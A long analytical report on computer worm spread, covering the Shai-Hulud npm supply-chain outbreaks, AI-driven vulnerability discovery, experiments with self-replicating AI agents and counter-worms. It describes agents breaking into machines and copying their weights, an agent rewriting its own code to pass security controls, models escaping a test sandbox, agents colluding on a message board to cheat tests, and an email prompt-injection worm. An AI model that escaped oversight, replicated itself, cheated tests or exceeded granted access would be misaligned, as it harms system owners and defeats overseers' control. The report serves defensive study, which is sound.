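Defenders now respond to some worms much faster than they did in the 2000s. The best recent evidence is Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm, a public registry where JavaScript programmers share code. In its two biggest outbreaks of 2026, outside researchers raised the alarm within an hour. But new versions of the worm have kept appearing since September 2025, and AI is finding software flaws faster than many maintainers can fix them.

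### How the worm spreads

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are pieces of code that other people maintain and share. A package often relies on many others, and a programmer's tools download them all automatically, sometimes in their newest versions. A maintainer usually needs a token, a kind of digital key, to publish a new version on npm.

Shai-Hulud steals these tokens. When somebody installs an infected package, the worm searches their computer for tokens and passwords. If it finds an npm token, it uses the token to publish new versions of other packages with itself added. The next maintainer who installs one of these versions passes the worm on in the same way.

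Code Red and Slammer sent themselves to random addresses, and a firewall can block such traffic. Shai-Hulud arrives in a download the user requested, so an ordinary firewall lets it in. The early versions also published themselves with valid access tokens, so there was no software flaw to patch.

### Four outbreaks

The first infected package appeared on 14 September 2025 at about 17:58 UTC, according to Krebs on Security (2025). GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs npm, learned of the attack the same day (GitHub, *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, 2025). The worm could infect up to 20 packages with each stolen token. It infected 195 packages from dozens of maintainers, according to a later count in Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. By 16 September, new infections had nearly stopped.

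The second outbreak, on 24 November, was four times as large. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages and estimates that the worm stole data from at least 500 GitHub users. This version could infect up to 100 packages per victim. If it could neither spread nor send out the stolen data, it tried to delete the user's files. The last infected release that Datadog saw came out at 18:00 UTC, between 14 and 18 hours after the first, depending on whose timeline is right.

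The software company Postman was one of the victims. According to Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*, an automated build installed an infected package, and the worm spread to 17 of Postman's own packages within 15 minutes. Staff noticed about three hours after the build began and cancelled the stolen token 27 minutes later. Chehab writes that infected versions were available for about six hours, but his timeline implies nearly eleven.

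In May 2026 the worm took six minutes to infect 42 packages from TanStack, a group of widely used programming tools. An outside researcher reported the attack 20 to 30 minutes later, according to TanStack's account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. The worm went on to infect about 170 packages on npm and PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python. Hartman (2026) reports in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that it kept spreading for two days.

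The August 2026 outbreak began when attackers took over the GitHub account of a developer whose packages include keyv, which has more than 150 million weekly downloads. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) counts 444 infected packages in under four hours. Going from one package to 444 takes nearly nine doublings, so the average doubling time was about 26 minutes, similar to Code Red's. The growth came in bursts because a single victim's credentials could let the worm infect dozens of packages at once.

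| Outbreak | Packages infected | First noticed | Removal | New in this version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | about 190 | same day | new infections nearly stopped within two days | spread through npm by itself |
| November 2025 | 796 | after about 3 hours at Postman | nearly 11 hours for Postman's last packages | up to 100 packages per victim; could delete files |
| May 2026 | about 170 | after 20 to 30 minutes | took hours for TanStack's packages | carried valid build certificates |
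| August 2026 | at least 444 | public alarm after 43 minutes | began after 64 minutes; some versions remained for over 7 hours | could run when a programmer opened an infected project |

The August figures show how far an infection can spread within an hour. Likhith's timeline lists only about a dozen infected packages before the first public alarm, and about 200 more by the time npm began removing them 21 minutes later. Both counts are approximate because the timeline gives one time for each group of packages.

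An automated feed run by StepSecurity, which published the timeline, flagged the infected versions within minutes of their release. If npm had automatically blocked every flagged release, it might have stopped most of the outbreak. But it would also have blocked some harmless updates, and the people who depend on them would have complained.

### What a central registry can do

npm can withdraw an infected version for everyone at once. Nobody could do this for Code Red, whose victims each had to patch their own machine.

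Quick removal can also end an outbreak by lowering the worm's reproduction number. Suppose that each victim's infected packages are installed by one new maintainer with a usable token every two hours. If the packages stay available for ten hours, each victim infects five others on average. If npm removes them within an hour, the average falls to 0.5 or less and the outbreak dies out.

A registry can also change the rules for all its users. In September 2025, npm began to reject uploads that contained known traces of the worm. In 2026, GitHub announced that a new version of npm would by default block the install scripts that the worm had relied on, which packages could previously run during installation. npm now also stops the most important accounts from publishing for 72 hours after someone changes the email address, to give the real owner time to object.

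GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits until a routine update is three days old before proposing it. npm removed most of the infected versions in these outbreaks sooner than that, so projects that waited would probably have avoided them. But waiting is dangerous when an update fixes a flaw that attackers can already exploit, so Dependabot still proposes security fixes immediately.

Governments reacted more slowly than the registry. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) came out nine days after the first outbreak began. NHS England issued an alert a day after the TanStack attack. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) two days after the August outbreak.

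npm's rules sometimes got in the way. Maintainers generally can't delete a package that other packages depend on, since this would break other people's software. Postman could therefore remove only 13 of its 17 infected packages itself, and npm took almost six more hours to remove the other four. TanStack faced the same problem with nearly all of its packages.

A registry also can't recall copies that people have already installed, or passwords that the worm has stolen. In November, the worm infected the computer of an engineer at the software company Trigger.dev about 16 hours after the first infected packages appeared, and more than two hours after the last infected release that Datadog saw. The attackers then used the engineer's credentials to enter the company's GitHub organisation.

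### Why the worm came back

Stolen credentials are one reason. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers can save some of the tokens they steal and use them to start a new outbreak weeks or months later. The registry may therefore look clean while attackers still hold tokens that could reinfect it. Similarly, frogs that carry the fungus that causes chytridiomycosis without becoming ill can start new outbreaks of the disease.

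The other main reason is that people kept improving the worm. Its developers can study each new defence and write a version that gets round it, and other criminals can adapt their code. A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the May outbreak, according to Akamai, but it isn't clear whether the same people were behind every version.

The build certificates show how a defence can become less useful. In September 2025, GitHub urged maintainers to adopt "trusted publishing", in which an automated release system proves its identity to npm without a long-lived token that a worm could steal. In May 2026, attackers got their code into TanStack's release system, which then used its trusted identity to publish the worm. The infected versions carried genuine certificates, which correctly showed which system had built them but did not show whether they were safe. Hartman describes this as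 the first documented case of its kind on npm.

The same thing happened in August, and later that month Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious versions with valid certificates. Antipov's *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (2026) describes a worm that appeared on both npm and PyPI in September and ran when people used the infected code, not when they installed it. The attackers may have been responding to the restrictions on installation scripts that GitHub had announced a few months earlier, although nobody has shown this.

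Some versions also interfere with the usual cleanup, in which victims cancel stolen credentials before cleaning their computers. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) describes an October version that infected the Tensorlake package and deletes the user's files if it detects that someone has cancelled the stolen tokens. The August version contained a similar trigger, so the SANS Internet Storm Center advised victims to disconnect and clean the computer before touching any credentials. Unit 42, a security research team, observed that the August worm's operators could also redirect it without updating the copies they had already released.

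But attackers could sometimes reuse an old version of the worm. In *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, Woollacott (2026) reports that an already documented version appeared in four npm releases after a gap of 111 days and got past the registry's malware scanning.

Defenders were slow to adopt one promising measure, requiring a person to approve every new release. Nicholas Weaver, who had helped to measure Slammer, called for this after the first outbreak and told Krebs on Security that without it such attacks would become "far more common". GitHub promised a version of it in December 2025 and introduced it in May 2026, eight months after Weaver's warning, but maintainers still have to turn it on themselves.

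The losses so far have been limited. Attackers used the TanStack outbreak to reach Grafana Labs and demand a ransom, but they didn't get into its customers' systems (Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026)). This was partly luck. The worm broke TanStack's automatic tests, and might otherwise have gone unnoticed for hours longer. In the versions that infected packages from UiPath and Mistral AI, a programming mistake stopped it from stealing credentials. The May worm also had a one in six chance of wiping computers with Israeli or Iranian settings, though a week later Hartman knew of no confirmed case.

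### Finding, fixing and installing

npm can end an outbreak by deleting packages, but closing a flaw in legitimate software takes more work. Somebody has to find the flaw, somebody has to write a patch, and the owners of the affected machines have to install it. AI has sped up these three steps by very different amounts.

Researchers are finding software flaws much faster. By mid-November 2026, they had recorded more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Many of these flaws had presumably existed for years, so the higher count doesn't mean that software suddenly became less safe. If defenders find and fix a flaw first, attackers can no longer use it.

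VulnCheck also found that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. But more flaws are being recorded, so at that rate attackers have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws from 2026, compared with roughly 700 from 2025. Defenders can save a lot of effort by first fixing the flaws that attackers will exploit, but they often don't know which ones those are.

#### Who can write the patches

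Large companies can write a great many patches. According to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) from Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, and credits language models for the volume. Microsoft usually bundles its Windows fixes into one monthly update, so customers don't have to install each one separately.

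Much of the world's shared code, however, depends on small groups of maintainers, many of them volunteers. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws there marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That means only about 4% were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, since some reports were probably recent and the ledger may not yet include some fixes. But the gap is so large that record-keeping delays probably don't explain most of it.

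A backlog lengthens the response time for every new flaw. Suppose a project receives 100 valid reports a week and its maintainers can fix 60. After a year, about 2,080 flaws are waiting, and a new one waits about 35 weeks if the maintainers work through them in order. If AI then doubles the number they can fix to 120 a week, they will still need two years to clear the backlog. AI can draft the patches, but somebody has to check that each one closes the flaw and doesn't break anything else.

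#### The race after a patch comes out

A patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. This used to take skilled people days or weeks. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, but five days in 2023. Halstead and Righetti reported that in 2026 Claude Mythos needed as little as 31 minutes after a Windows patch came out.

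Installation hasn't sped up nearly as much. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of exploited flaws in firewalls and similar equipment within the year, taking a median of 32 days. These figures predate the 2026 surge, and owners can move faster in an emergency, as they did with Microsoft's email servers in 2021. But a hospital often has to test a patch before installing it, and restarting some machines means interrupting care.

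Speeding up only the first two steps has a limited effect. Suppose a flaw takes 100 days to find, 20 to fix and 30 to patch on most machines. If AI makes finding and fixing ten times as fast, the total falls from 150 days to 42, but attackers who learn about the flaw from the patch still have 30 days to use it.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

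This supports Boudry's view that defenders can keep up. If the attacks are familiar, organisations can prepare for them with existing defences, such as patches, stronger logins and offline backups. The low share of flaws that attackers exploit also fits this view.

However, existing defences don't help organisations that haven't adopted them, as WannaCry showed in 2017. The centre's finding also covers only the attacks it saw, and a more skilful attacker is more likely to go unnoticed.

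If AI makes attacks easier to launch, they can do more damage in total even if defences stop the same share of them. Suppose an organisation's defences stop 99% of attacks. If it faces 100 attacks a year, about one succeeds. If AI raises that number to 1,000, about ten succeed.

The unfixed flaws are a harder problem, because an organisation can't install a patch that nobody has written. It can still limit the damage, for example by keeping vulnerable machines off the internet. But attackers can use similar AI models to look for the thousands of flaws in the maintainers' backlog.

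## AI agents that copy themselves

In the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026, people still chose the targets and directed the AI. An AI replicator would find its own next target, break in and leave a working copy of itself there. Research teams have built agents that can do most or all of this, and some of the copies made further copies. But the agents spread hundreds or thousands of times more slowly than Slammer, and onto machines that the researchers had deliberately left vulnerable.

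To copy itself in full, an AI agent has to transfer its model's weights, the billions of numbers that result from training. These are the largest part of the copy and can fill more than 100 gigabytes. The agent also needs a harness, the software that lets the model run commands and keep track of its work. It then has to start the model on the new machine, which usually requires a graphics processor (GPU) with plenty of memory.

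### Early tests

In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described "rogue replication" as a distinct danger, in which AI agents acquire resources for themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. Anthropic and OpenAI had both treated self-copying as a warning sign in their safety policies but later gave it less weight. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) recounts that Anthropic first listed it as a capability that would trigger stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release. Meanwhile, success rates in the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

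In 2025 Pan and colleagues gave 32 models from eight families the same general-purpose harness and tested whether each could copy itself. Eleven succeeded. The agents already had access to the machine they were copying themselves to, so they mainly needed ordinary computer skills, such as copying files, starting programs and fixing errors. The experiment did not show that any model could get into somebody else's computer.

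### Breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research also required agents to break into the target machine. In each attempt, they gave an agent one instruction and the address of a machine running a web application built for the test, with a single, fairly simple flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the machine, copy a model onto it and start the model. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

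Agents running on Claude and GPT models couldn't copy themselves because companies don't release those models' weights. They copied the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead, while the Qwen agents copied their own weights.

| Agent | Copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
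| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

Nearly all of the rise from 6% to 81% within a year came from what Claude did after the break-in, in the routine work of moving large files and setting up software. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 attempts, but it transferred the weights in only eight and got a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 took control 35 times and got 29 working copies. The targets were too easy to reveal any improvement in hacking.

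Refusals offer little protection. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 requests, but rewording a request often got the model to comply, and anyone can remove an open-weight model's safety training by training it further.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make more copies. They started Qwen3.5-122B from a machine that an earlier agent had set up, and gave it a new target with a different flaw. The success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The copies had the same weights as the original and still took control of nearly every target, so the fall probably reflects differences in the targets and set-ups, not deterioration in the copies.

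In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with no human help after a single initial instruction. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different flaw, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it there, though the last copy was ready to continue.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

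Unlike Palisade's agents, which started with a known target, the agent in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had to explore a network it had no information about. The researchers, mostly based in Toronto and Cambridge, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines resembling a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. Each machine had at least one planted security flaw of a kind common in real companies. The researchers released one agent, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times.

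The agent ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. On average, it took full control of about 23 machines and installed working copies on about 20. In most runs the copies made further copies for several generations, and the longest chains reached seven.

Only 44% of attempts gained full control. When an attempt failed, the agent had usually chosen a sensible approach but made a mistake in the code. The worm then retried, often from another infected machine. If each attempt independently had a 44% chance, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time. The real attempts were evidently not independent, since an average of about ten machines resisted every attempt all week.

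Most of the copies could not run the model themselves, because 28 of the 33 machines had no GPU. Those copies sent their queries to machines that could run it. To save equipment, the researchers also ran the model for all the agents on a shared pool of GPUs, which they acknowledge may have made the worm spread faster. They tested installation separately, and the agent installed and started the model on a new GPU machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

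### Spreading through household devices

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a replicator could do without powerful GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they conclude that small models "may be months away" from copying themselves across internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes.

Part of their evidence concerns hardware. They bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each, connected them and split a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of device.

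Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already complete many of the individual steps, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, could do the whole sequence in a simplified test, spreading to all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. The researchers had left those devices open to anyone on the network, so they treat this result as an upper bound. The "months away" forecast assumes that small models will keep improving at their past rate, in which case they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

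The experiments together cover each part of the process, but none covers all of it. The model that ran on real TV boxes did not spread, and the model that spread did so on simulated devices where breaking in was made easy. Zhou and Freeman say that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's assessment that the experiment also revealed significant obstacles.

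Saxton's small test illustrates one of them. He put a model with one billion parameters on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and asked it to control three imaginary devices. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than he could read, but it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list. A larger version would not fit in memory alongside the computer's normal work. Six prompts in one evening are not a thorough evaluation, but a replicator on such devices would face the same choice between a model that fits and a model that makes fewer mistakes.

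### How fast the copies spread

The four-machine chain made three copies in 161 minutes, or about one every 54 minutes. If every copy kept copying itself at that rate, their number would double every 54 minutes. The Slammer worm doubled in 8.5 seconds, about 380 times faster.

That is too generous to the AI agent, since Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in only about a third of its attempts. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, the number of copies grows by a third every 54 minutes. The doubling time is then

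54 × ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 130 minutes

In the Toronto and Cambridge experiment, the worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, which is 4.4 doublings, or one every 38 hours on average. The table shows how long each replicator would take to spread from one machine to 75,000, about as many as Slammer infected, if it kept doubling at the same rate and never ran short of targets.

| Replicator | Doubling time | Time to reach 75,000 machines |
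|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | just over 2 minutes |
| Qwen3.6-27B, if it never failed | 54 minutes | 14.5 hours |
| Qwen3.6-27B, if a third of attempts succeed | 2 hours 10 minutes | 35 hours |
| Guan and colleagues' worm | 38 hours | 26 days |
| Household replicator, if "days" means two | 2 days | 32 days |

The figures for AI agents are rough. Palisade demonstrated its four-machine chain only once, and its agents didn't have to search for targets. In the 33-machine network, the number of infected machines at first rose at a roughly steady rate, whereas unchecked doubling would have made it rise faster and faster. The network may have been too small for doubling to show, because a handful of agents could soon be working on most of the remaining machines. But the experiment doesn't prove that the worm would have doubled every 38 hours in a larger network.

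Even so, the differences in speed matter. The Slammer worm spread too fast for anyone to stop by hand, but people might have a day to stop an AI replicator that doubled every two hours, and weeks to stop one that doubled every two days. Cheap household devices are unusually hard to defend, though, because many never receive security updates.

One kind of AI worm could spread much faster because it copies only text. It doesn't need to carry a model, since its victims are already running one. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2024 that a message can contain instructions that make an AI email assistant pass them on to other people's assistants. The worm can reach only people who use a susceptible assistant, and the company that provides the assistant can change it for everyone, much as npm can withdraw a package.

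### Why one patch is not enough

WannaCry relied mainly on one flaw, so a single patch protected a computer from it. Guan and colleagues' worm looks for whatever flaw each machine has. Some of the planted flaws were user mistakes, such as leaving a default password in place, rather than software faults.

Suppose that owners fix any given flaw on 90% of machines. A worm that knows only that flaw can infect the remaining 10%. If a worm can use any of k flaws, and owners fix each one independently, the share of machines it can infect is

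1 − 0.9^k

The vulnerable share is 41% for five flaws and 88% for 20. In practice it would be lower, because an owner who fixes one flaw is more likely to fix the others. But the share still rises with every method the attacker can use, so a level of patching that would contain an ordinary worm may not contain this one.

The worm could also use flaws newer than its model. Three extra machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The agent looked up published information about these flaws and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The worm's human developers did not have to write a new version, whereas the developers of Shai-Hulud had to do so each time.

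A third difference is that the agent occasionally rewrote its own code after a failure or to get past a security control on the machine it was using, although Guan and colleagues had not told it to improve the code. They could therefore no longer trust its records of what it had done, and had to check each machine independently. They had placed all the containment measures outside the machines the agent could control.

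These changes are relevant to Müller and colleagues' argument that imperfect control selects for replicators that escape it. An agent that edits its code and then copies the edited version would produce the inherited differences that such selection requires, and it would make those edits in response to an obstacle it had just met. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the tools it used changed, but the model itself did not become more capable.

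Cleaning machines one at a time may not work well either, because the copies share stolen passwords and can reinfect a machine after its owner cleans it. Guan and colleagues say that disabling any subset of infected machines would not stop the worm. That claim seems too strong, because most copies depend on the few machines that run the model. Disconnecting all of those machines at once would leave the other copies unable to plan, but defenders would first have to find them, including any outside their own network.

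### Reasons for doubt

The main objections to taking these experiments as a warning are that AI models are large and easy to notice, need expensive processors, and have succeeded only against weak defences. The 2026 results weaken some of these objections more than others.

#### Large files

Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes. Moving that in under an hour requires a connection of more than 260 megabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second would need about 13 hours.

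A smaller model would be easier to copy. A compressed model with 26 billion parameters, at half a byte each, takes up 13 gigabytes and would need about an hour and a half on the same connection. On the TV boxes, generating text would be the slow part. At 0.39 tokens a second, writing 10,000 tokens of plans and commands takes about seven hours. This fits the estimate of a day or more per copy reported in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026).

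Not every infected machine needs the whole model, either. In the 33-machine network, most copies consisted only of the harness.

#### Noticeable traffic

The transfer is easier to notice in some places than in others. It is very unusual for a TV box to send gigabytes to another TV box. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic expects internet providers to be able to detect such transfers, and suggests that they could quarantine infected customers. So this objection is a good one for household devices.

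Detecting a copied model is harder at companies that already work with AI, where people move large models around every day. Palisade's agents also transferred the files in several ways, so there was no single pattern to look for. In some attempts, the agent worked out that the model was available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, and decided by itself to download it from there. A network operator would see only an ordinary download from a popular site. Hugging Face could block the model, but that would also cut off everyone who uses it legitimately.

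#### Costly processors

Few servers on the internet have a suitable GPU, which limits how many full copies could exist, whatever the doubling time. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding such servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. They did not test whether their agents could find them.

But the hardware requirement is falling. Qwen3.5-122B needed two of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did better on a single older processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and it is small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards. A worm like the Toronto and Cambridge one also needs only a few GPUs to direct many simpler machines.

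Household devices are plentiful but have little computing power. A criminal network called Kimwolf infected more than two million of them, mostly TV boxes. According to Stanciuc, a replicator on that scale would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, or one H100 for every 50,000 devices. A company could rent 40 H100s for $100 to $160 an hour at the prices above. Such a replicator would not be a powerful mind, but it could still do a lot of damage, for example by flooding websites with traffic.

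#### Weak test defences

The strongest objection is that these tests used poorly defended targets. Palisade's targets had no web application firewall, no limit on repeated attempts and no software to detect intruders. They also stored login details where an attacker could find them, which is rare in real web applications. Guan and colleagues used no antivirus or active defences either. They say their results show how their worm handles realistic flaws, but not whether it could find the occasional vulnerable machine in a well-protected network or survive while defenders hunt it.

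No experiment here shows whether self-copying agents could defeat a real company's defences. The nearest evidence comes from an accident with stronger models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that in July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then got into Hugging Face's production systems. So some AI models can get past such defences, but these models were not copying themselves, and they were probably far too large to run on the machines that a small open-weight model could use.

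#### Whether an AI would try

An agent that can copy itself may not try to. Palisade's agents copied themselves because the researchers told them to, and the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by the end of 2025.

Other researchers have provoked attempts at replication by putting models in particular situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of computers. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting goals for rewriting a shared program. The agents attacked one another with self-replicating malware. The malware was an ordinary program, so Claude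 was not copying itself, but the researchers had not asked for malware.

The objection also applies only to an AI that acts on its own initiative. A criminal can instruct an open-weight model to spread, as the researchers did, and the model would only need to follow the instruction.

### How long developers take to notice

The experiments measured how fast an AI replicator can spread, but not how fast people would respond, because nobody was trying to stop it. In 2026, AI agents did things on real systems that their developers had not intended. Those incidents give some indication of response times, although none of the agents was replicating.

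The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face, which the company announced on 16 July and described as unusually automated. It went to the police before it knew who was responsible (Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. Booth describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

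Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that about 1,200 agents had been using a message board to cooperate on cheating in their test, and that around 700 took part in the attack. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, roughly seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, but OpenAI missed this and other chances to discover what the agents were doing. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses the message board and how far the company's safeguards covered internal tests.

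OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own transcripts. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic published these cases on 30 July.

That search missed a fourth case, which dated from January 2026 and which Anthropic found only in August (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In October it reported more unintended actions, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data. Some involved American government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our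 evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes their real-world impact as minimal.

A replicator might be noticed sooner than these delays suggest. An agent that keeps moving large files and attacking new machines leaves far more traces than one that breaks into one system and stops, and the August Shai-Hulud outbreak led to a public alarm within 43 minutes. But OpenAI and Anthropic had unusually good records of what their agents had done, while the owner of an infected server would have no transcript to search.

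Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, from a 2024 Mandiant report. Whether that is fast enough depends on the reproduction number. If a copy makes one attempt an hour and succeeds in a share s of them, and somebody removes it after T hours, then

R = s × T

At the 6% success rate from the third step of Palisade's experiment, defenders would have to remove each copy within about 17 hours to bring R below 1. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% rate, they would have three hours. If they took ten days, R would be about 14 at the lower rate and 80 at the higher one, for as long as the replicator could find new machines. Stronger defences would both lower the success rate and give defenders more time to find each copy.

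## Programs built to hunt or outcompete a replicator

If people respond too slowly to a replicator, they could release another one to fight it. This counter-replicator would spread to the same machines, then patch them, delete the original or use up the computing power it needs. The one large trial of this idea, the Welchia worm of 2003, removed a harmful worm but also disrupted networks that the harmful worm had not affected.

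### Welchia against Blaster

The Blaster worm, which led Microsoft to change the Windows firewall settings, appeared on 11 August 2003 and infected more than 100,000 computers within a week. On 18 August somebody released another worm, Welchia (also known as Nachi), which entered computers through the same flaw. Bekker reported in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (2003) that Welchia tried to download Microsoft's patch and removed any copy of Blaster it found.

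Welchia searched for new victims by sending out test signals so fast that they clogged local networks, while Blaster, the worm it removed, had searched more slowly. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White Worms Don't Work*, conclude that Welchia disrupted networks far more than Blaster did.

The US Navy's experience is the clearest example. The Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch because earlier patches had caused problems. Its antivirus software had protected it from Blaster but did not detect Welchia, which entered the network on Monday afternoon, according to IT World Canada. Web services on 50,000 PCs almost stopped, and the Navy contained the worm only by Wednesday morning (Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003)). The network had about 97,000 users, so roughly half were affected. Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, cites a report that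 put the share at three quarters.

Welchia also forced Air Canada passengers in Vancouver to check in by hand, according to CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*. The State Department had to quarantine the network it used to check visa applicants for links to terrorism, and the system was down for nine hours (IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*). The security company Symantec said Welchia was even preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster (ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat*, 2003).

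Welchia presumably patched many of the machines it entered, but it came too late to explain most of Blaster's decline. The number of machines spreading Blaster began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak and levelled off before Welchia appeared. Blaster was still infecting new computers a year later. A Microsoft manager quoted by eWeek said that there were almost no infections on computers with Service Pack 2, the Windows update that turned on the firewall. That update seems to have given more lasting protection than Welchia did.

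Welchia was also hard to remove. The network operator Van Dussen (2004) estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* that people had cleaned only 20% to 30% of the infected machines by the start of 2004. The worm then deleted itself from the rest as they restarted.

Welchia was a poor test of what careful defenders could do. Weaver and Ellis point out that it left a back door on the machines it infected, and they think its author patched them mainly to keep rival worms out. A better-designed worm could have left no back door and searched more slowly, though the slower search would have made it less able to catch a fast worm.

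### Why a counter-worm starts too late

Weaver and Ellis simulated a race between two equally fast worms, one harmful and one that protects machines. There were 300,000 vulnerable machines, and each infected machine probed 200 addresses a second, so infections doubled about every 50 seconds. The harmful worm took about four minutes to infect 30 machines. When the protective worm started from a single machine at that point, it typically saved less than 3% of the vulnerable machines.

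The result follows from simple arithmetic. Two worms that grow at the same rate keep the same ratio of copies until they run out of machines. If the protective worm has W copies when the harmful one has B, the share of machines it eventually protects is about

W / (W + B)

If the protective worm has one copy when the other worm has 30, it saves 1/31 of the machines, or about 3%. If both worms start at the same moment with one copy each, the protective worm saves half.

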